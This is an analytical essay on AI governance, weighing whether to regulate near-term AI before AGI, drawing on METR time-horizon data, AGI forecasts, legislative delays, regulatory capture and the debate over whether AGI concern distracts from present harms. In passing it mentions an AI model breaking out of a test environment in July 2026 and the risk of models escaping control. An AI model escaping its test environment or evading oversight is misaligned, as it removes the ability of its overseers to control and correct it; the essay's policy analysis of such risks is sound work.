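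### The cases people remember

People who look for precedents tend to find successes, because successful institutions last longer and attract more historians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 institutions began with a small problem and later faced a large one, and that six of them coped. If historians wrote about five of the six successes and four of the 24 failures, a reader would see a success rate of 56% (five of nine) when the true rate was 20%.

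A fair test would choose new technologies without regard to how things turned out, then compare governments that began with the smaller problem to those that went straight to the larger one. Stix and Maas cite Asilomar as a success for cooperation among experts, but they at least set it beside a failure in nanotechnology. With only a handful of cases on each side, though, any difference could easily be due to chance.

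The bias is worse for permanent harm. Regulators can learn from a failure only if they can still act afterward, so every historical example of such learning comes from a failure that people survived. The record would look the same whether the world had been careful with nuclear weapons or just lucky.

The weaknesses in these institutions are more reliable evidence than their successes, because people usually hold the institutions up as models and rarely remember what they left out. Asilomar did not cover private research, the IAEA left the largest nuclear arsenals alone, and both gaps have lasted for decades.

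## What can go wrong if near-term AI is governed first?

Asilomar and the IAEA started with narrow mandates and left gaps that remain open. Critics of governing near-term AI first fear that AI institutions will do the same. Institutions built for today's AI might come too late for AGI, be too rigid to change, or focus on the wrong problems. Building them might also use up political support or leave officials without access to the laboratories that matter. Building AGI institutions first would carry different risks.

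### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years later, on 2 August 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and works out how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully about half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled 9.8 times, growing about 900-fold, in the 1,929 days between the EU's proposal and the start of enforcement. A horizon of one minute would have grown to 15 hours.

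METR estimates that the horizon has doubled faster in recent years, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate if a legislature started today and took as long as earlier ones did.

| Delay | Days | Doubling every 196.5 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 1,929 | 900 times | 28,000 times | 3.6 million times |
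| The same, counted from the European Parliament's June 2023 text on these models | 1,145 | 57 times | 430 times | 7,800 times |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 359 | 3.5 times | 7 times | 17 times |

The largest number shouldn't be taken literally, since it would turn a 12-hour horizon into more than 20,000 years of full-time human work. But over five years, a modest difference in the doubling time changes the result enormously, so legislators can't know what kind of AI will exist when a slow procedure ends. California's row also somewhat understates how long the state took. SB 53 replaced a February 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed, and counting from that February, the process took almost two years.

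### What the time horizon measures

A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes rather than 12 hours. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have results that a computer can check, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of what people do in a working day.

The horizons are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too cautious.

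The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human completion times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the doubling time while allowing for such errors. It changed by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

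Real work is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He seems right that AI can do less in practice than these forecasts suggest, but his claim that the gap is widening is less clear, because the success rate doubled in seven months.

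Models are even weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR added some of these tasks in November, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

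A longer horizon also affects some laws much more than others. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring means the same thing whether the software can do a one-minute task or a one-month task, but a requirement that a person oversee the system becomes harder to satisfy as the system takes more steps between human checks.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. On the 5th, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

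Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since these forecasts can change this much because of one report, another report could reverse the change.

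Other people's dates are later:

- The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.
- Demis Hassabis has said 2028 or 2029 for human-level AI.
- Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, guessed in 2025 that transformative systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035. He gave this range in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* and said he wouldn't be surprised if it were wrong in either direction.
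- Arvind Narayanan still expects AI's effects on society to take decades.

These people are forecasting different things, which accounts for some of the spread. Most of it is real disagreement.

A supporter of the sequencing argument can reply that a law specifically for AGI would also take time. If Congress began one now and took as long as the EU, enforcement would start in March 2032. If AGI arrives next year, governments will have to use the powers and staff they already have, many of which come from regulating ordinary technology. Institutions can also be useful before they mature. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, sent binding requests to developers of advanced models in its first month of enforcement.

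The reply defends work on near-term AI but doesn't justify leaving AGI until later. Someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, a 30% chance of arriving from 2029 to 2032, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. A plan ready at the end of 2032 would then be in time in only 30% of cases, while one ready at the end of 2028 would be in time in 60%. The earlier plan is worth a good deal of extra money and effort, even to someone who thinks AGI in 2027 is unlikely.

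### Early choices that last

A body that starts in time may still take the wrong form. Its founders have to decide what it covers, who belongs and what it may do. Members then get used to these choices, and some benefit from keeping them. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt.

One treaty's design can determine another's. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) traces the use of targets and timetables from a treaty on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to the Kyoto Protocol and most of today's climate pledges. The Montreal Protocol was very good at solving the problem it was designed for, ozone depletion, but for years it made climate change worse. It encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members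 took nearly three decades to agree to reduce them.

Existing AI governance already has limits that could matter for AGI. The UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to assess military uses, so it could have little to contribute if an army built the first AGI. The EU's AI Act borrows from product-safety law, so companies can argue that it doesn't cover tests inside their laboratories.

Cihon and colleagues ask whether one central organization would work better than a patchwork of separate ones. A central body has more power, and small countries and charities can afford to attend its meetings. But it is slow to create. Nineteen countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the round of talks that began in 1986. A central body can also be brittle. A weak one that survives may block better proposals, and one that fails in public may make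 governments reluctant to try again. The paper concludes that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork.

Good design can reduce the danger. Cihon and colleagues mention scheduled renegotiation, separate modules that members can add later, and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. But a sunset clause can also undermine a safety rule, because opponents who could not repeal the rule may still be able to delay its renewal until it lapses.

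Path dependence is a reason to be careful about whichever institution comes first, and it applies at least as strongly to a world agency for AGI. A country can rewrite its law on hiring software on its own, but an agency with 150 members would need most of them to agree before it could change even a badly outdated definition of AGI.

### Rules that miss their purpose

A law could require hiring software to invite men and women to interviews at similar rates. A vendor could comply and still rank every woman below every man when the employer chose whom to hire, so employers would go on discriminating.

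Winter and Bullock call this kind of failure governance misspecification in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. Legislators often can't write their purpose into a rule that people can easily apply, so they use a proxy, something simpler that usually goes along with it. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. A rule is misspecified when its proxy no longer serves its purpose. An underinclusive rule misses cases it should cover, and an overinclusive rule covers cases it shouldn't.

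Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but the law was too broad. It defined an autonomous vehicle partly by the use of artificial intelligence to drive without a person's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass a more precise one.

Congress made the opposite mistake in 1992, when it regulated digital recorders to limit the copying of music. It expected people to use digital tape, and its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. MP3 players later copied music from hard drives, and a court held that the law did not apply to them. The law was obsolete in less than six years.

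The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American export control on supercomputers. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so officials repeatedly raised the limit until it reached 85,000 million in 2000. Although buyers could by then link many unrestricted computers together and outperform most supercomputers, the government kept this kind of limit until 2006.

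The proxies used to regulate AI might become outdated faster. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a simple model to recognize images at a given accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. A fixed threshold covers more harmless models as computing gets cheaper and misses more dangerous ones as methods improve.

Rules for today's AI may also fail to cover AGI because they suit a different kind of system. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers designed their regulatory tools for predictive AI, which scores or classifies things, as hiring software does. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, differs in its training process, outputs and supply chain. An auditor can compare the scores that a hiring tool gives to men and women, but a model that can write almost anything has no equivalent list of scores.

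Winter and Bullock recommend stating the purpose in the law itself, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still works, and letting agencies update it quickly. US export controls on AI chips show that an update can take effect quickly but still come late. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to stay within the rules. The department announced a new rule covering the modified chips in October 2023, and it took effect in less than a week, but the gap in the rules had already been open for about a year.

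Misspecification would probably be a bigger problem for AGI-specific rules, since legislators know less about AGI than about hiring tools. Officials can learn from ordinary AI that proxies become less reliable over time and how companies get around them. But they will have to learn from advanced models which measurement will show that a model is about to escape control.

### Goodwill, polarization and capture

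Passing a law takes political effort and makes enemies. Employers who resent a rule on hiring software may later fund the campaign against a bill on AGI, and voters who dislike warning labels on chatbots may oppose the next proposal even though it is more important. One party may also come to see all AI regulation as the other party's cause.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht worries about the political climate in which governments will decide what to do about superintelligence. He expects AGI to displace many white-collar workers and frighten countries that lack access to it, leaving governments open to drastic measures, some of them disastrous. He thinks most detailed policies for superintelligence written today will address the wrong problems, because nobody knows enough about the systems. He would rather prepare for job losses, widen access to AI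 and help officials understand the technology.

Leicht's argument for starting with near-term problems is different. He wants to protect the conditions for good decisions, and he might not think a rule on hiring software helps with that. He also assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and he acknowledges that most of his argument won't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, as Lifland and colleagues now do.

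Failed and delayed laws provide some evidence on goodwill. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would overlook smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject. Dean Ball had opposed the first bill because he wasn't confident enough about when the risks would arrive. He supported the second after OpenAI's o1 model showed the kind of reasoning he had said would change his mind. The veto didn't prevent a later law, and the argument over SB 1047 may have helped the next bill. But SB 1047 was about advanced models, so it can't show how much goodwill is lost by regulating ordinary AI.

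The EU provides better evidence on that point. Its legislators postponed the duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models, so any political damage was to the near-term rules themselves.

Polarization also seems limited among the public. In September 2026, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Politicians differ more than the public does. Ball predicted in 2025 that opposition to AI would increasingly take the form of campaigns against data centres and that the politics would grow coarser. The November ballots confirmed at least the first prediction.

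A regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises, a problem known as capture. Cihon and colleagues note that a single central body gives companies one convenient place to lobby, and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Separate bodies don't solve the problem, since a rich company can lobby all of them. Ordinary rules can also strengthen large companies because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If complying costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm earning $10 million and 0.01% for one earning $10 billion. After years of such rules, governments negotiating over AGI could be dealing with fewer and more powerful companies.

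A regulator that dealt only with AGI would be at least as easy to capture as one that also covered near-term AI. It would supervise perhaps half a dozen companies, depend on them for information and hire from the same small group of experts. A body that also hears from unions, patients and rejected job applicants has more people watching it. The objection still matters when choosing near-term rules, because rules that impose high costs for a small benefit use up political support that a government may need later.

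### If AGI stays secret

Rejected applicants could sue Workday because they knew that employers had turned them down, but a dangerous AI model could exist without anyone outside the laboratory knowing. The laboratory's executives might tell only a security agency, and officials who had spent years learning to enforce consumer and civil-rights law would then have no part in deciding what to do about the model.

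METR's investigation at Anthropic shows how much AI progress can happen out of public view. The public had never used the models that METR credited with speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best one reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure should be treated with caution because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

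Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own development closely. In August, it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's later report that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, close to the threshold. But Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing from the public version of the report. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement about whether a private company is near a threshold it set for itself.

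Governments have also moved some of their own work towards security, as the British and American institutes did in 2025. The shutdown bill in Congress would rely on the Department of Homeland Security. Leicht warns that governments might hastily nationalize AI development in the name of security, which could concentrate power permanently.

There is also evidence of openness among AI companies. Anthropic let METR, an outside group, spend 11 weeks with its data, and METR says the company shared much more than METR had expected. OpenAI publishes measurements of how AI is changing its research and says the law should require laboratories to track and report signs of self-improvement. SB 53 already requires some reporting on the risks of companies' internal use of their models. But much of this openness is voluntary, and Anthropic could decline to invite METR again.

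Supporters of the sequencing argument can say that courts, legislators and journalists who are used to questioning AI companies will be harder to shut out. That may help slightly, but experience does not give a regulator of hiring software the right to enter a laboratory or read classified documents. Legislators would have to create that right, for example by requiring developers and security agencies to report to a committee whose members have clearance. An agency created specifically for AGI would need the same outside supervision, and perhaps more, because it might be keeping the secrets itself.

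### The opposite mistake

A government persuaded by these objections might build its AGI institutions first and leave ordinary AI for later. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues against such haste. He writes that a prediction may be good enough to guide his own life without being good enough to justify a policy that affects millions of people. He points out that the compute thresholds SB 1047 would have written into law were out of date even before Newsom vetoed it. Legislators who regulate something that doesn't exist yet have to guess what it will be like and what dangers it will pose, and those guesses may stay in law long after people learn they were wrong.

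Inexperienced officials would also make more mistakes applying the law. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency tests 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, and that its test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The agency would stop 108 models, only 9 of them dangerous. If years of testing cut the false alarm rate to 1%, it would stop about 19, and nearly half of those would be dangerous. Staff could get that practice on advanced models, as Britain's institute has, but they would need it before they were given the power to impose bans.

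The public might not accept the agency's decisions either. Suppose the agency had never helped anyone with a complaint, and then it withdrew a popular product to prevent a disaster that most people didn't expect. If the alarm turned out to be false, the agency might lose its powers before a real danger appeared.

Waiting also has risks. A reader replied to Ball's essay that caution can lock a country into inaction during the years that matter most, and that good policies may become harder to pass as AI politics grows more bitter. A premature law may also be easier to undo than a disaster. Nevada, for example, fixed its driverless-car law by passing a second one.

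Mowshowitz would reject any plan that doesn't work both if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and if it doesn't. A programme that regulates only hiring software would do badly if superintelligence came that soon. If it came late, an agency whose only power is to ban superintelligence would have little to do for years, and its budget would be easy to cut. Ball favours "no regrets" policies, which are worth having whether or not transformative AI arrives. One candidate is a duty to report any model that breaks out of a test environment, which would have been useful in July 2026.

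## Does attention to AGI crowd out present harms, or the reverse?

For a decade, critics have argued that attention to AGI distracts from present harms. A committee that spends a morning on escaped models, for example, can't spend it on hiring software. Critics use this distraction argument to make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
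|---|---|
| People who hear about AGI worry less about present harms | Experiments on what people think after reading about AGI |
| AGI takes research money and legislative time away from present harms | Budgets and hearing schedules in which work on present harms shrinks because of AGI |
| AGI talk helps companies avoid rules that would cost them money now | Companies' positions on particular bills |

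AGI talk could leave the public's worries unchanged and still take up a legislature's time, so evidence against one claim doesn't refute the others.

### The complaint and a reply

In the 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford argued that worry about machines becoming smarter than humans was "a distraction from the very real problems" with existing AI, such as discrimination. She wrote that warnings about such machines had attracted millions of dollars.

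*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, went further. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one. It said this image also helps technology firms, because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", and lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

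The complaint returned in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI". Sinha thinks this has happened at least once a year since 2023. If so, attention to safety must fade between these episodes, leaving some time for other subjects.

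Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered Nature's editors in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They call it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. Nature published a reply from them that October, titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

Price and Connelly mainly argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price and Connelly suggest a very crude upper limit of one in 10 million,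 roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. They doubt that Nature's editors could know that AI's risk is lower.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show how a government should divide a fixed budget between that risk and biased hiring tools. Price and Connelly also don't answer the editors' point that talk of doom helps technology firms.

### What people worry about

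Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to AI's existential risks reduces public concern about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in a single style so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would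 be.

The table shows how reading headlines about existential risks changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
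| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the larger third experiment did not replicate this result. The drop still deserves some attention, because its p-value was below 0.01 before the adjustment and the third experiment included no Britons. Overall, though, the experiments count against the idea that frightening people about AGI makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. The effects were also small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent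 to 28 readers in 100 each moving up one point.

Later polling fits this. In October 2026, a month after Coxon's warning, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of human extinction.

A survey can't show what happens in a legislature, though. Participants can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a committee with 20 hearing days has to choose which harms to cover. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for months of news, and legislators listen to donors, party leaders and lobbyists as well as the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

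### Research on safety and research on ethics

Most researchers who study AI's dangers belong either to the AI safety community, which works on keeping capable systems under control, or to the AI ethics community, which works on fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of those papers.

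They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community. A chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

Some of their other results are less striking. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network. About half of the 4,564 authors also had keywords from both fields in their papers.

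A map of co-authors can show that two fields are separate, but not whether they compete. They compete only if they draw on the same limited resources. If a donor who cares only about extinction gives $10 million to AI safety, AI ethics has probably lost nothing. But if a public research council with a fixed budget moves $3 million from ethics to safety, ethics has lost $3 million.

Growth over time is somewhat better evidence. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, which works out to an increase from 4.6% to 6.0%. So safety overtook ethics, but ethics also grew overall. Ethics might have grown faster if safety hadn't become fashionable. Its share fell to 4.2% at the main machine-learning and language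 conferences, but these counts can't show why.

Silva and Oduro are more concerned about what safety researchers leave out. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Their most useful examples are papers showing that filters for toxic language, which are meant to make models safer, harmed speakers of African American English. Safety researchers could miss such a harm even if ethics research were fully funded.

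### Time in legislatures

American states have struggled to pass general laws against discrimination by AI. MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* reports that in 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed one, Texas scaled back its proposal, Connecticut's failed again, and Colorado delayed a law it had already passed. In May 2026, Colorado removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (2026). Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws on frontier models.

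Resistance from employers could explain the failures just as well as distraction could. Most of these events took place in different states, and California's work on one bill did not cause Virginia's governor to veto another. California also passed both SB 53 and the ban on leaving dismissals to AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a clearer case of a public body turning away from a present harm, since it announced in 2025 that it would not work on bias. But it took on work against criminal misuse of AI at the same time, so the government's interest in national security may have mattered more than concern about AGI.

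Attention to advanced AI can also bring attention to ordinary problems. After the incidents of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about privacy policies as well as safety incidents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

### What companies say and what they lobby for

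The online essay *AGI Hype* argues that a company's best bet is to steer legislators towards AGI. If they write rules only for AGI and it never arrives, companies can profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions on their use of copyrighted work and little obligation to be open about their algorithms. If AGI does arrive, nobody knows which rules would suit the companies. One reader objected that a company's motive for predicting AGI has no bearing on whether AGI is near.

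The essay also assumes that rules for advanced AI place no burden on developers until AGI exists. SB 53 already imposes duties on the largest developers, and the Sanders and Casar bill would immediately stop their biggest training runs. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have good reason to oppose both.

If companies really preferred distant rules to present ones, they should have welcomed laws on frontier models. Their record is mixed:

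- **OpenAI.** In 2023 its leaders asked for an international authority with power to inspect and audit superintelligence projects. In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, the company wrote to the governor and urged the state to "harmonize" with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critic's list of company positions, counts this as opposition, while Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance on the bill.
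- **Anthropic.** It supported SB 53 and opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. On SB 1047 it first raised concerns, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.
- **Meta.** It called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it. In New York, it and Google's parent company concentrated their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). In November 2026 its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

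OpenAI's conduct suggests that it prefers rules that are far away in both time and place, whether or not they concern AGI. It could say that it always wanted international rules, not a different set in each state, but a company that had asked for inspectors should not have found it very hard to accept a duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to explain as a distraction, although a law can also help the companies it regulates, as the danger of regulatory capture shows. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the two companies were lobbying for opposite kinds of state law, so "the industry" may not have a single strategy.

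Federal lobbying also covers both subjects. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae. The issues Anthropic listed included children's online safety, electricity costs and export controls. OpenAI's included copyright and security tests for frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that naming a bill in a filing doesn't show whether a company supports it, and that spending money doesn't prove the company got what it wanted.

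The timing counts somewhat against the argument of Nature's editors, because bills against the companies increased in a quarter when alarm about advanced AI was unusually high. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, links the rise in lobbying spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

The editors' claim about investment is also uncertain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people more afraid.

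### Do present harms crowd out AGI?

People who worry about AGI complain that attention to present harms crowds out their concerns. They can point to the UN's scientific panel, where some members reportedly resisted discussing anything hypothetical, and to the conferences, where ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by nine to one in 2020.

Even the growth of AI safety research is weaker evidence of attention to AGI than it seems. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave well. That research might help with AGI, but it also helps companies make the chatbots they sell more reliable.

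So the research that bears most directly on losing control of AI looks neglected, at least at these conferences, though the count leaves out the technical reports and preprints where developers also publish. As with ethics, this apparent neglect doesn't prove crowding out. Nobody has shown that research on deception went unfunded because the money went to research on bias.

In 2016 Baum suggested that near-term and long-term AI risks might both get too little help because few people in government understood AI, a shortage due partly to much higher pay at companies. He argued that closer links between governments and AI experts would reduce both kinds of risk. If expert staff are the main shortage, hiring more of them would do more for both problems than settling which deserves priority.

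### Evidence that could settle it

Sudden events offer the best test of crowding out in legislatures, because they raise interest in one subject without changing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the Hugging Face breach a committee went from ten hearings a year on present harms to seven, and from two on advanced AI to eight. Suppose also that a similar committee with no authority over advanced AI went from ten hearings on present harms to nine. The first committee held three fewer hearings on present harms but would probably have held one fewer anyway, so advanced AI displaced about two. Since advanced AI gained six hearings, most of the new attention came from extra time.

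The same method could test whether attention to present harms crowds out AGI. Researchers could check whether the bodies that took up the January 2026 scandal over Grok's sexualized images did less work on advanced AI in the months that followed. If each subject lost hearings when the other was in the news, both complaints would be right.

Researchers could track research money through the budgets of individual funders and the proposals they turned down. To study company interest, they could collect the letters that companies send about bills on hiring, privacy and copyright, and count how often companies cite AGI as a reason to wait. The distraction argument would gain strong support if sponsors dropped those bills after receiving such letters while similar bills elsewhere survived.
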